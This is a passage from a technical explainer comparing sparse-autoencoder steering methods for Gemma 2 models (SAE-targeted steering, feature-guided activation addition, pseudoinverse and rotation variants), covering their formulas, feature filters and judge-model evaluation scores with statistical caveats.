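That is 0.45 here, and 0.71 when M_j and Mb are at right angles. With λ = 1, the vector opposes the shared pattern Mb exactly as strongly as it raises the target, for every feature, regardless of how much the target overlaps with Mb. An engineer can recover the lost effect with a larger steering scale, but this also causes a larger disturbance.

In the example, the formula corrects feature 2 only because b is concentrated on it. Adding a third feature with M_3 = (0, 5) and a zero in b does not change Mb or the three steering vectors. The subtraction makes the side effect on this feature worse, since M_1 alone raises it by 4, while the vector for λ = 0.6 raises it by 5 and the one for λ = 1 by 4.47.

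A similar problem may explain a failure that Chalnev and colleagues saw with their London vector. At steering scales above 160, well beyond the best setting, the rollouts became almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. Fashion features are off-target, but nothing in the formula suppresses them.

### What the constant contains

Most of the entries in b are close to zero. Chalnev and colleagues list the largest ones for Gemma 2 2B:

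| Feature | Entry in b | Share of tokens it fires on | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | −0.97 | 42% | Very large activations on the marker that opens a text |
| 7507 | 0.85 | 48% | Large activations on the opening marker |
| 2291 | −0.65 | 62% | No clear pattern |
| 12342 | −0.41 | 27% | Repeated patterns |
| 7541 | −0.41 | 42% | No clear pattern |
| 1322 | −0.37 | 14% | No clear pattern |
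| 2620 | 0.35 | 98% | Every position after the second |
| 6810 | 0.34 | 45% | Mostly copyright licences |
| 2514 | 0.31 | 1% | The opening marker |

A positive entry means that steering tends to raise the feature regardless of direction, and a negative entry means that steering tends to lower it. All but one of these features fire on a large share of ordinary tokens. The opening marker is identical in steered and unsteered rollouts and nothing comes before it, so its activations should cancel when the unsteered average is subtracted from the steered one. The changes in features 1041 and 7507, which are tied to that marker, must therefore come mostly from the many other tokens on which they fire.

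Subtracting frequently firing features may remove meaningful information from the model's state. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the part of the residual stream that these features describe and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had almost no frequently firing features, so the original ones were describing something in the model's state and were not a by-product of training.

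Features 2291 and 7541 also appear in their study, at the same layer of the same model. Each has a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction, so each pair defines one line. Which member of a pair is active seems to depend on the subject being discussed. In one text, 7541 and its partner separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another they separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering along the line moved the model's continuation towards whichever subject the feature had marked in that text. A judge model could not decide in 4% of cases when it compared the continuations with examples from the same text, and in 71% when the examples came from other texts.

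The subtracted term tends to raise both features because b has negative entries for them, and the effect on the text may vary with context. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with −Mb alone, almost every rollout at a scale of 100 contained a proper noun. The judge's coherence rating also rose slightly.

### Why ignoring the other features might work

The first term of the formula ignores off-target features, yet it steers fairly well. Chalnev and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the scales. A direction that strongly affects many features raises the loss quickly, so it reaches the limit of 0.5 at a small scale, where it has only a small effect on any one feature. Rescaling all vectors to length 1 removes the differences in scale, but the small effect remains in the data.

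Suppose two vectors each raise the wedding feature by 0.02 per unit of scale. The first disturbs little else and reaches the limit at a scale of 100, while the second disturbs much more and reaches it at 25. The recorded effects are 2 and 0.5, so the regression credits the first vector's direction with four times the effect. M_j therefore points more towards directions that raise feature j without disturbing much else.

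Some algebra shows what sort of correction this is. Assume that a push of size α along x changes feature j by α(x · g_j), where g_j is the model's true sensitivity. Write α(x) for the scale that the loss rule assigns to x. If the training vectors average to zero, the least-squares fit is

M_j = A g_j, with A = [mean of xxᵀ]⁻¹ [mean of α(x) xxᵀ]

The matrix A does not depend on j, so it shrinks the directions that needed small scales equally for every target. Under this assumption, the loss rule makes the vector avoid directions that damage the model in general, but not the features that are unwanted for a particular target. The assumption is only approximate. If effects were proportional to the push and the training vectors pointed evenly in all directions, b would be close to zero.

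Independent evidence supports the premise that directions differ greatly in sensitivity. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated a model's early-layer state towards various directions, kept its length constant and measured how much the later computation changed. The most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least, measured by the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Khan and colleagues' finding that crowded features tend to need smaller scales is weaker support, because they measured the scale needed to increase refusals. A small scale is a sign of damage in the loss rule, but in their experiment it was partly a sign that neighbouring features were helping to increase refusals.

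Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found two departures from a linear fit. Pushes had almost no effect until they passed a threshold, and an even mixture of two concept directions had to go further than either direction alone. The extra distance is small, about 5% for two equally sensitive directions, based on the exponent they fitted. The threshold matters less than it might, because a push large enough to raise the loss by 0.5 should already be past it.

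A bigger weakness is that loss measures side effects only roughly. A vector could add an irrelevant topic to fluent text while hardly raising the loss, or raise the loss a lot through a few features. Duan provides indirect evidence that vectors with similar effects on the output can differ in their side effects. Duan matched features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy on the expected size of their effect on the output, and in Llama 3.1 8B the clean group still disturbed fewer later features per unit of effect. The benefit was only partial in Gemma 2 2B, the main model that Chalnev and colleagues used. Duan also used small single-step pushes, which are far from the conditions of the loss rule.

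A direct test of the loss rule would refit the approximator on vectors with the same fixed scale, then compare the steering. The published ablations all use an M fitted to data from the loss rule, so they test other parts of the method.

### Solving exactly, or rotating

An obvious alternative to the formula is to ask the approximator for exactly what the engineer wants: an increase in feature j and zero change in everything else. No vector can deliver this, because it sets 16,384 conditions on only 2,304 numbers. The pseudoinverse, a standard tool for such problems, finds the vector with the smallest total squared error. Up to its length, the result is

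x = (MMᵀ)⁻¹ M_j

This is the first term of SAE-TS with an extra factor that accounts for the predicted effects on all other features. In theory, it should be more specific. Chalnev and colleagues tested it on nine topics and took the best score across all steering scales for each topic. The score, from 0 to 1, is the product of a judge model's ratings for hitting the topic and for coherence.

| Topic | SAE-TS | Pseudoinverse | Rotation steering |
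|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.246 |
| Christian | 0.330 | 0.003 | 0.087 |
| Conspiracy | 0.373 | 0.064 | 0.407 |
| French | 0.319 | 0.191 | 0.372 |
| London | 0.538 | 0.072 | 0.275 |
| Love | 0.423 | 0.268 | 0.385 |
| Praise | 0.284 | 0.064 | 0.283 |
| Want to die | 0.187 | 0.168 | 0.217 |
| Wedding | 0.543 | 0.057 | 0.531 |
| Average | 0.3600 | 0.1197 | 0.3115 |

The pseudoinverse did worse on every topic, and its average was slightly below the 0.1290 for plain steering with the feature's decoder vector. The approximator's predictions for other features are apparently not reliable enough, or not relevant enough, to use this way.

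The wedding result suggests one reason why. Any text about weddings raises features for invitations, marriage and female relatives, and the pseudoinverse treats those increases as errors. It solves for a vector that raises the wedding feature while leaving those related features unchanged, and such a vector may not produce normal wedding text. Noise could be a second reason. The factor (MMᵀ)⁻¹ magnifies the directions that, according to the fit, barely move any features, and M is least reliable in those directions because their signal is weakest. Chalnev and colleagues don't test either explanation.

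The comparison also changes two things at once, because SAE-TS subtracts the Mb term and the pseudoinverse, as described, does not. The paper gives no scores for M_j alone, so these results don't show how much each half of the formula contributes to the advantage.

Rotation steering, the last column in the table, starts from a practical problem. SAE-TS can only target a feature if the approximator has a column for it, and an engineer may want one that exists only in some other SAE. Chalnev and colleagues look for a single rotation that turns decoder vectors into good steering vectors:

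1. They multiply M by the SAE's table of decoder vectors. The result, C, is the sum of M_j d_jᵀ over all features, and it records how the two sets of directions line up.
2. They split C into C = UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, which separates a matrix into two rotations and a stretch.
3. They drop the stretch and keep R = UVᵀ. Among all matrices that preserve lengths and angles, R brings the decoder vectors closest to the columns of M, with longer columns counting for more.
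4. For any feature i, from any SAE for the same layer, they compute v = R d_i, rescale it to length 1 and subtract Mb/‖Mb‖ as before.

(The paper prints the product as d_i R. With d_i as a row of numbers, that would apply the rotation backwards, so the order here is the one that matches the fit.)

Rotation steering's average score of 0.3115 is below that of SAE-TS, but only because of Christianity and London. On the other seven topics rotation steering averages 0.349 and SAE-TS 0.339, though a gap that small means little with only nine topics. One fixed rotation, with no knowledge of the individual target, therefore recovers most of the gain over plain decoder vectors. Much of what the approximator learns seems to be a general relationship between the direction that represents a feature and the direction that produces it in text. Some features do need individual measurement, since steering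 towards London scores 0.006 with the decoder vector, 0.275 with the rotated one, and 0.538 with London's own column in the approximator. All nine topics already had features in the approximator, so the test did not cover the rare or missing features that motivated the method.

### What the method requires

An approximator works for only one layer of one model, so a new layer needs new training data. If Chalnev and colleagues used 896 rollouts of 32 tokens for each vector, as in their earlier measurement, the 50,000 vectors required generating about 1.4 billion tokens, not counting the search for each vector's scale. Once fitted, the approximator can produce a vector for any of its 16,384 features with almost no further computation. Chalnev shared a model and a dataset from the project on Hugging Face in November 2024.

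Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced FGAA in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, reusing SAE-targeted steering's approximators without refitting them. They steered only at layer 12 because collecting new data takes a long time and no approximators for other layers were public.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) designs the vector without generating text. Morise estimates how a vector changes each feature's chance of firing, using the SAE's weights and how often features fire on example texts, and assumes these statistics stay roughly constant as the model writes. This takes far less computation but leaves out how the model responds to the vector. For the month vector, such an estimate would predict more of the month feature, whereas the rollouts contain more digits.

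The approximator can't target a concept that lacks its own SAE feature, because it has no column for that concept. Chalnev and colleagues also warn that the two models they tested, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, share an architecture, so the method may work differently on others.

SAE-TS takes the index of one feature as its input, so the engineer still has to search the SAE's labels for the feature that best matches the behaviour they want. This is easy for weddings, but praise or anger may have several partial matches.

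## How does feature-guided activation addition choose its target features?

Feature-guided activation addition (FGAA) chooses its target features by comparing how strongly each feature fires on two sets of texts, one with the wanted property and one without it. According to *Qwen-Scope*, this is one of two usual ways to find features for steering. The other, which SAE-TS uses, is to search written descriptions of the features. With FGAA, the engineer therefore supplies example texts instead of a feature's index, and the target can combine several features. This helps when the SAE has no single feature for a concept, as Chalnev and colleagues found with London in Gemma 2 9B.

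### From example texts to a difference vector

Soo and colleagues need very few examples. For love, they used ten wanted texts, including "I love you" and the single word "Love", and ten unwanted ones, including "You mean nothing to me" and "Hate". The model reads each text up to layer 12, and the SAE encodes the state at every token. FGAA averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a text, then over the texts in each set, and subtracts:

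v_diff = (1/|X⁺|) Σ f̄(x) − (1/|X⁻|) Σ f̄(x)

X⁺ and X⁻ are the sets of wanted and unwanted texts that the two sums run over, and f̄(x) lists each feature's average activation on text x. The result has 16,384 entries, one per feature, and an entry is negative if its feature fires more strongly on the unwanted texts.

FGAA does the same subtraction as CAA, but on SAE feature activations instead of the model's hidden states. The SAE encodes only states from real text, so FGAA avoids the misleading results that Mayne and colleagues got from encoding a CAA vector. The differences are in the same unit as the feature effects in SAE-TS, average activation over text that the unsteered model reads. FGAA can therefore use the difference between two sets of texts directly as the target for how steering should change the model's own text.

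### Three filters

Most of the 16,384 differences are noise, or have nothing to do with love. FGAA turns v_diff into a much shorter target t:

1. Set the entry to zero for every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens.
2. Set it to zero for every feature that fires most strongly on the marker that opens a text.
3. Of the remaining entries, keep the n₁ largest positive ones and the n₂ most negative ones, and set the rest to zero.

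(The paper writes the last step as joining two lists. Its tables show signed values attached to particular features, so the version here is the one that matches them.)

Without the 1% rule, common features dominate the difference. If a feature fires strongly on 40% of tokens, its average activation will differ between almost any two small sets of sentences, whatever they are about. Sun and colleagues found that some of these features track how far a token is from the start of the text, so a difference in length alone would change their averages without helping to distinguish love from hate.

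The 1% threshold is strict, though. In the SAE that Chalnev and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B, about 130 of the 16,384 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on 0.8% of tokens. The threshold could easily remove a feature for a broad but relevant subject.

Soo and colleagues added the second rule after noticing that some features peak on the opening marker. These features often introduced artefacts into the generated text and contributed little to the intended effect. Averaging probably makes the problem worse. Suppose such a feature has an activation of 110 on the marker and zero everywhere else. If the average includes the marker, the feature scores 55 on a one-word text and 10 on a ten-word sentence (counting one token per word). A set with a few more one-word texts would then score higher on that feature.

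The third rule removes weakly activated features. Soo and colleagues plotted the 100 largest entries for each of their nine topics and saw a few high values followed by a long run of low ones. They guessed that the few high values capture most of the topic. They developed all three filters by looking at activation patterns, and they say it is hard to measure how well the filters work because interpreting features is qualitative.

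### What the approximator does with the target

FGAA uses the effect approximator that Chalnev and colleagues fitted to steered text, and its formula is almost the same as theirs:

s = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The engineer then scales s and adds it as in SAE-TS. Mt is the sum of the columns of M weighted by the entries of t, t_1 M_1 + t_2 M_2 + … + t_F M_F. If t has a single non-zero entry, for feature j, then Mt points along M_j and the formula becomes SAE-TS with λ = 1. Soo and colleagues ran SAE-TS this way for their comparisons.

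The formula finds the vector with the largest total of predicted effects, weighted by t. This is looser than their description of the step as solving for the steering vector that produces the target effects. In the two-feature example from the previous section, where M_1 = (3, 4) and M_2 = (4, 0), suppose the target is three times as much of feature 1 as of feature 2. Then Mt = (13, 12), and a vector of length 1 in that direction raises feature 1 by 4.92 and feature 2 by 2.94. The ratio is about 1.7 instead of 3 because the two columns overlap. Solving for the requested effects exactly would take something like the pseudoinverse, which did badly when Chalnev and colleagues tried it.

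A zero in the target t therefore means that the feature doesn't count, so filtering a feature out of t doesn't stop the steering vector from raising it. Only negative entries in t and the Mb term push against raising a feature, and the filters don't apply to Mb. The nine largest entries in b would all fail the filters, since eight belong to features that fire on at least 14% of tokens and the ninth belongs to a feature for the opening marker.

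Soo and colleagues also divide t by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They report that this steers better than dividing by its Euclidean length, but they are unsure why. The choice can't matter in the printed formula, because multiplying t by a positive number doesn't change Mt/‖Mt‖. The difference they saw must come from sampling noise or from code that doesn't match the formula.

FGAA's vectors are close to those of SAE-TS, with an average cosine similarity over the nine topics of 0.89 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.93 in Gemma 2 9B. Their similarity with CAA vectors was only 0.23 and 0.26. FGAA and SAE-TS share M and subtract the same Mb term, so they are hardly independent, although Soo and colleagues conclude that they converge independently on similar solutions. If two first terms are at right angles to Mb and have similarity ρ, subtracting Mb/‖Mb‖ from each raises their similarity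 to (1 + ρ)/2, so two unrelated targets would have a similarity of 0.5. By this formula, the 2B model's average of 0.89 corresponds to about 0.78 between the first terms, and its lowest value, 0.77 for praise, corresponds to about 0.53.

### The praise target

Soo and colleagues also use the topic of praise to show how the positive and negative entries differ. The table gives the target for Gemma 2 2B with n₁ = n₂ = 10.

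| Positive features | Value | Negative features | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence starters and transitions (4667) | 3.130 | Scepticism and criticism (13367) | −2.093 |
| Positive feedback and encouragement (709) | 2.062 | Misbehaviour (1024) | −1.568 |
| Positive adjectives and admiration (4267) | 1.545 | Behaviour changes (9118) | −1.545 |
| Positive evaluations, recommendations (3423) | 1.373 | Negative descriptions and crime (4561) | −1.415 |
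| Mathematical notation and statistics (1178) | 1.338 | Disappointment (11281) | −1.108 |
| Quality and reliability (4248) | 1.259 | Possessive pronouns (787) | −1.079 |
| Service and philanthropy (12929) | 1.177 | Professional conduct (15620) | −1.047 |
| Good wishes (10019) | 1.148 | Humour and sarcasm (15) | −1.021 |
| Exclamation marks and enthusiasm (6668) | 1.056 | Emotional turmoil (718) | −1.019 |
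| Encouragement and validation (991) | 1.040 | Fatigue and distress (12851) | −1.014 |

Most of the positive features are recognisably about praise, but the largest is for sentence starters and the fifth largest is for mathematical notation. Together they make up 30% of the positive total. With n₁ = 1, the target for praise would contain only the sentence-starter feature.

The love target is messier. Its largest entry is for expressions of love (3.090), but the next nine include conjunctions, forms of "to be", possessive pronouns and references to personal accountability. The example texts explain at least the conjunction feature, since five of the ten love texts contain "and" and none of the ten unwanted texts does. CAA keeps every such difference too, but FGAA produces a readable list of features, so an engineer could delete the conjunction feature before building the vector.

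Deleting features by their labels is risky because the labels can be misleading. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote them after seeing the texts on which each feature fires most. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such descriptions are based only on activations, not on the feature's influence on the model. The descriptions can also be wrong about activations. Soo and colleagues list feature 12110 among those that peak on the opening marker, yet its description is about numerical or mathematical notation. The mathematical feature in the praise target could be a similar case that the filter did not remove.

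A feature with an irrelevant label may also be useful. Morise designed a vector to make Llama 3.1 8B safer against jailbreaks and inspected its ten most influential features. Four fired on dangerous content or on phrases that accept or refuse a request. The other six fired on phrases like "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", yet the vector got the best overall safety ratings of the steering methods Morise compared. A sentence-starter feature could similarly help steer toward praise, perhaps because compliments in the examples open in a particular way, but nobody has tested the praise target without that feature.

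An engineer can't tell what the model will write by reading the target, either. For conspiracy theories in Gemma 2 9B, Soo and colleagues list seven positive features, with labels about government and intelligence agencies, political correctness, corruption, power struggles, the processing of information, legal action and the word "the". Five of the six texts they print from the model at the best steering scale are about aliens, but none of the seven labels mentions aliens, and only one of the ten wanted texts does.

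### How many features to keep

Soo and colleagues chose n₁ and n₂, the numbers of positive and negative features, by trial. They first tested different combinations for anger and praise in Gemma 2 2B, generated ten texts for each, and scored them with the same behaviour × coherence score that Chalnev and colleagues used. Adding positive features helped up to a point and then made little difference. For praise, that point seemed to be between 6 and 11 features. Adding negative features often lowered the score and gave inconsistent results, so they set n₂ to 0 from then on.

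They then tried every n₁ from 1 to 8 for all nine topics in both models, with 30 texts per setting, and kept the best value for each topic. Their main tests used at most eight positive features and no negative ones, so they did not use the full praise target in the table. For anger in the 9B model, the best value was 1, and the one feature kept was the one they had chosen by hand for SAE-TS, so the two methods produced identical vectors.

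With 30 texts per setting, which value of n₁ scores best depends partly on chance. If the scores of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.3 (a plausible guess on a scale from 0 to 1), an average over 30 texts has a standard error of about 0.055. The highest-scoring of eight equally good settings would look about 0.08 better than it is. Soo and colleagues say that the best n₁ and n₂ seem to depend on the topic, which makes general advice difficult, but some of that dependence could be noise.

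Later work found the same levelling off with far more features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma 2 2B with 100 to 1,500 features, ranked in four ways, including by difference in average activation. Performance rose quickly and then stalled or fell. They also combined the 50 best-ranked features with 32 random draws of 50 from the next 100. Some of these combinations steered better than the top 100 features, although a few would do so by chance even if the ranking made no difference.

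Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features and some of them get low ranks. To correct for this, they add features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. When they ranked by average activation in Gemma 2 2B, this raised the success rate only from 46.9% to 47.5% for steering sentiment and from 73.77% to 73.79% for reducing toxic text. In Llama 2 7B, the success rate for reducing toxic text rose more, from 80.8% to 85.3%. Ranking by average difference is therefore imperfect, but a better ranking hardly improved the results, at least in Gemma 2 2B.

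### Why negative features hurt

Soo and colleagues attribute the failure of negative features to the fact that texts showing a concept have a lot in common, while texts that don't show it can be about anything. For praise, the positive features are closely related, such as encouragement, good wishes and positive feedback, but the negative features range from crime to humour. Pushing against all the negative features at once may suppress language that the model needs for coherent writing. They suspect that steering a model away from something is inherently less effective than steering it towards something.

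The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from two topics with ten texts per setting. The argument relies especially on the poor scores when n₁ was low and n₂ was high. For praise, however, n₁ = 1 leaves sentence starters as the only positive feature, and ten negative features outweigh it four to one. That target contains no praise feature, so its poor scores are weak evidence about avoidance in general.

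How scattered the negative features are also depends on the unwanted texts the engineer chooses. Soo and colleagues say that negative features are highly sensitive to this choice. For love, the unwanted texts express hatred or indifference, and four of the ten negative features are about indifference, disdain, criticism or doubt. The positive list is only slightly more focused, with five of its ten features about love, romance or intimacy. For conspiracy theories, the unwanted texts are a mixture of sober statements and small talk. One of them is about tomorrow's rain, and a weather feature is among the six strongest negative ones, so with n₂ = 6 the vector would push the model away from talking about the weather.

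Another explanation may lie in the effect approximator. Activations can't go below zero, so steering can't lower a feature that is already inactive. If a feature fires on 0.5% of tokens with an activation of 10, its average is 0.05, and no steering vector can reduce it by more than that. By contrast, steering towards weddings raised the wedding feature's average by 2.35. Chalnev and colleagues' 50,000 training vectors therefore contain plenty of information about what raises a rare feature and almost none about what lowers it. A negative entry makes FGAA subtract the direction that raises the feature, and the linear function predicts a large fall that cannot happen. The vector still changes the model's state, which has unintended effects.

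If this is right, negative entries should work for features that are already active in the unsteered text. The Qwen team successfully suppressed a Chinese-language feature that was already active. FGAA's 1% rule removes many of the features that are often active in ordinary text, so most of the remaining negative features have little activation to reduce. A direct test would compare negative entries for active and inactive features, and it would need more than ten texts per setting.

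Other methods also leave out the negative side. *ContrastiveSteer*, the selection method in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), compares texts on the target topic with general text and sets every negative difference to zero. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) keeps only the features with the largest differences from a neutral set. To suppress a behaviour, it collects texts that show the behaviour and finds the features specific to them. This gives suppression a coherent target, unlike a handful of miscellaneous unwanted sentences.

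FGAA selects features automatically, but it still depends on its examples and on approximators that others fitted. Those approximators cover only two layer-12 SAEs, one for each Gemma 2 model, so a target can contain only features from those SAEs. Better examples would improve the target t, but any errors from the original fitting of M would still affect the steering vector.

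## What did the evaluations of the two methods measure?

Chalnev and colleagues designed a test that measures how well a steering vector gets a model to write about a topic while keeping the text readable. Soo, Teng and Balaganesh (2025) used the same test with minor changes in *Steering Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, a revised version of the FGAA paper. On the smaller of the two models they tested, SAE-TS scored well above CAA and single-feature steering, and FGAA scored higher still. On the larger model, the differences were smaller. Neither evaluation counted the off-target features that motivated these methods.

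### Nine topics, one prompt and one judge

The topics are anger, Christianity, conspiracy theories, the French language, London, love, praise, wanting to die and weddings. The test has five steps for each topic and method:

1. Build a steering vector and rescale it to length 1.
2. Let a base model, Gemma 2 2B or 9B, continue the words "I think" while adding the vector, multiplied by a steering scale, at every token of layer 12. Chalnev and colleagues collected 256 rollouts of 32 tokens, or about 25 words each. Soo and colleagues collected 100 rollouts of 33 tokens.
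3. Have GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rate each rollout from 1 to 10 for the topic and, separately, for coherence.
4. Rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiply them. The result is the behaviour × coherence score.
5. Repeat at other scales and report the highest score.

The judge's criteria are short and easy to meet. For coherence, the text must be coherent and grammatically correct. For London, it must mention London "or anything related to London", and for love, it must contain words about love or express love. One of the six love texts that Soo and colleagues print uses the phrase "we simply love" about the wedding photos of a celebrity couple.

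Chalnev and colleagues describe the coherence score as a check that steering preserves the model's general capabilities. But the judge grades only coherence and grammar, so a model could lose its knowledge of chemistry without its score dropping.

### What the product hides

Multiplying the two ratings means that a vector has to do reasonably well on both. A vector that never mentions the topic scores 0, and so does one that produces only gibberish. Between those extremes, very different vectors can get the same score. Each of these three would score 0.36, the average for SAE-TS on the 2B model:

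| Behaviour | Coherence | Product | What the texts might be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Nearly always on topic, often broken |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | Often on topic, almost as readable as unsteered text |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 | On topic about half the time, more readable than unsteered text |

An engineer would probably care which of these they were getting. Both papers plot the two ratings separately in their appendices, which partly solves the problem.

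Unsteered text from the 2B model gets a coherence score of 0.64, equivalent to an average rating of about 6.8 out of 10, perhaps partly because the texts stop after 32 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. A vector that put every text perfectly on topic without changing its coherence would therefore score 0.64, not 1.

The score also depends on whether the ratings are multiplied before or after averaging. Chalnev and colleagues describe averaging first. If half the texts are on topic but unreadable and the other half are readable but off topic, both averages are 0.5 and the product is 0.25, even though no text is both on topic and readable. Multiplying the two ratings for each text and then averaging would give 0. Soo and colleagues' formula doesn't show which order they used.

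Taking the best score over all scales favours strong steering. Write B for the behaviour score and C for the coherence score at scale α. At the peak of the product,

B′/B = −C′/C

where the primes are rates of change with α. Pushing harder pays as long as behaviour rises by a larger percentage than coherence falls. If doubling behaviour from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts coherence from 0.64 to 0.33, the score still goes up slightly, from 0.064 to 0.066. A developer who needed readable text would stop earlier.

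### The scores

These are the averages over the nine topics:

| Evaluation | Model | CAA | Single feature | SAE-TS | FGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TS paper | Gemma 2 2B | 0.2165 | 0.1290 | 0.3600 | |
| SAE-TS paper | Gemma 2 9B | 0.2531 | 0.2184 | 0.3376 | |
| FGAA paper | Gemma 2 2B | 0.2201 | 0.1404 | 0.3650 | 0.4702 |
| FGAA paper | Gemma 2 9B | 0.2729 | 0.2267 | 0.3467 | 0.3979 |

The two teams' averages agree closely, so the scores are at least repeatable. The two sets of results aren't fully independent, because Soo and colleagues reused the effect approximators from SAE-TS.

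CAA's score has changed more. Chalnev and colleagues acknowledge fixing a bug in their CAA baseline, which probably explains why CAA averages only 0.123 in another set of their scores for the 2B model. Those scores accompanied the finding that SAE-TS beat both baselines on eight of nine topics in the 9B model. In the corrected results, CAA beats SAE-TS on four of the nine.

The results by topic for Gemma 2 2B are below. The first three columns of scores are from the SAE-TS paper and the last four from the FGAA paper.

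| Topic | CAA | Single feature | SAE-TS | CAA | Single feature | SAE-TS | FGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.167 | 0.081 | 0.242 | 0.155 | 0.078 | 0.264 | 0.322 |
| Christian | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.350 | 0.090 | 0.355 | 0.482 |
| Conspiracy | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.229 | 0.336 | 0.373 |
| French | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.047 | 0.304 | 0.391 |
| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.557 | 0.519 |
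| Love | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.149 | 0.432 | 0.580 |
| Praise | 0.133 | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.170 | 0.306 | 0.268 | 0.591 |
| Want to die | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.187 | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.220 | 0.364 |
| Wedding | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.551 | 0.610 |

In the first evaluation, SAE-TS clearly beats CAA on seven of the nine topics, ties with it on conspiracy theories, and loses on Christianity. London and weddings account for two-thirds of SAE-TS's total lead. Without those two topics, the lead averages about 0.06.

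FGAA scores highest on eight of the nine topics, all except London. Its lead over SAE-TS averages 0.105, and about a third of that comes from the praise topic. The SAE-TS score for praise may reflect a poor choice of feature, since adding the same feature's decoder vector did slightly better (0.306 against 0.268).

On Gemma 2 9B, Soo and colleagues found a less consistent pattern:

| Topic | CAA | Single feature | SAE-TS | FGAA |
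|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.241 | 0.162 | 0.236 | 0.212 |
| Christian | 0.380 | 0.174 | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Conspiracy | 0.420 | 0.275 | 0.320 | 0.413 |
| French | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.391 | 0.441 |
| London | 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.341 | 0.343 |
| Love | 0.380 | 0.107 | 0.288 | 0.544 |
| Praise | 0.252 | 0.425 | 0.538 | 0.579 |
| Want to die | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.127 |
| Wedding | 0.265 | 0.290 | 0.571 | 0.560 |

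FGAA leads on only four topics here: French, London, love and praise. CAA leads on anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories, and it also beats SAE-TS on love and wanting to die. Soo and colleagues say that CAA does better on sentiment, but of the three topics where it leads, only anger is a sentiment. They also suggest that FGAA's effectiveness changes non-linearly with model size, but two models are too few to show whether a trend is linear.

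Some of these differences are noise. For anger on the 9B model, the FGAA and SAE-TS vectors are identical, yet they scored 0.212 and 0.236. If individual texts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 (the same guess as for FGAA's search over n₁), an average over 100 texts has a standard error of 0.03. A gap of less than about 0.08 between two methods on one topic could then easily be due to chance. On the 9B model, FGAA and SAE-TS differ by more than that only on conspiracy theories and love, and FGAA scored higher on both.

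The choice of topics adds further uncertainty, because one of the nine, love, accounts for more than half of FGAA's total lead over SAE-TS on the 9B model. A paired t-test across topics gives a p-value of about 0.01 for FGAA's lead on the 2B model and about 0.11 on the 9B model. So the evidence that FGAA steers better than SAE-TS is fairly good for the 2B model and weak for the 9B model.

### London

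The approximator's contribution is clearest for the London feature. Steering the 2B model with that feature's decoder vector scored 0.006, almost zero. The texts that Chalnev and colleagues print for this vector, at a scale of 120, never mention London and are partly incoherent; one begins "I think this is 369".

CAA did a little better, at 0.048. At a scale of 160, its sample texts mention a Thames boat trip and a pint by the harbour, so the vector seems to represent some associations with the city but not its name.

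SAE-TS scored 0.538. At its best scale, 100, three of the four sample texts are about London: an exhibition at the National Portrait Gallery, a family home in north London and a new *Sherlock* series. The fourth is about New York's fashion scene.

The judge rates one text at a time, so it can't detect the collapse into fashion shows and art exhibitions at higher scales. A vector that produced the same fluent sentence about London 256 times could get an excellent score. Chalnev and colleagues report that London's behaviour score kept rising with the scale, to above 0.9, and that only falling coherence lowered the product.

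The London topic also has a large effect on the averages. Without it, the 2B averages in the SAE-TS paper are 0.338 for SAE-TS, 0.238 for CAA and 0.144 for single-feature steering. SAE-TS still leads, but its lead over CAA falls from 0.14 to 0.10.

The 9B model's SAE has no feature specific to London, so FGAA should benefit from being able to combine several features, one of its main claimed advantages. Soo and colleagues say they gave SAE-TS a single relevant feature and let FGAA choose its own set. The scores were 0.341 and 0.343, so automatic selection made no visible difference in the case that seemed to suit it best.

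### Why did steering make text more coherent?

As the steering scale increased, coherence with SAE-TS rose from 0.64 without steering to about 0.71, then fell. Coherence did not rise with CAA or single-feature steering. The rise is surprising because adding a vector to a model's internal state should make its writing worse, or at best leave it unchanged.

SAE-TS includes the same term, −Mb, in every steering vector, whatever the topic. Chalnev and colleagues were suspicious of this term, so they steered with it alone and compared it with random vectors. Coherence stayed flat and then gradually declined with random vectors, but with −Mb it rose to a peak of 0.72 at a scale of 60 and then dropped quickly.

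One of the paper's two explanations is that the constant b may include features for incoherent text. Subtracting Mb would then push the model towards cleaner writing, and the improvement would be real.

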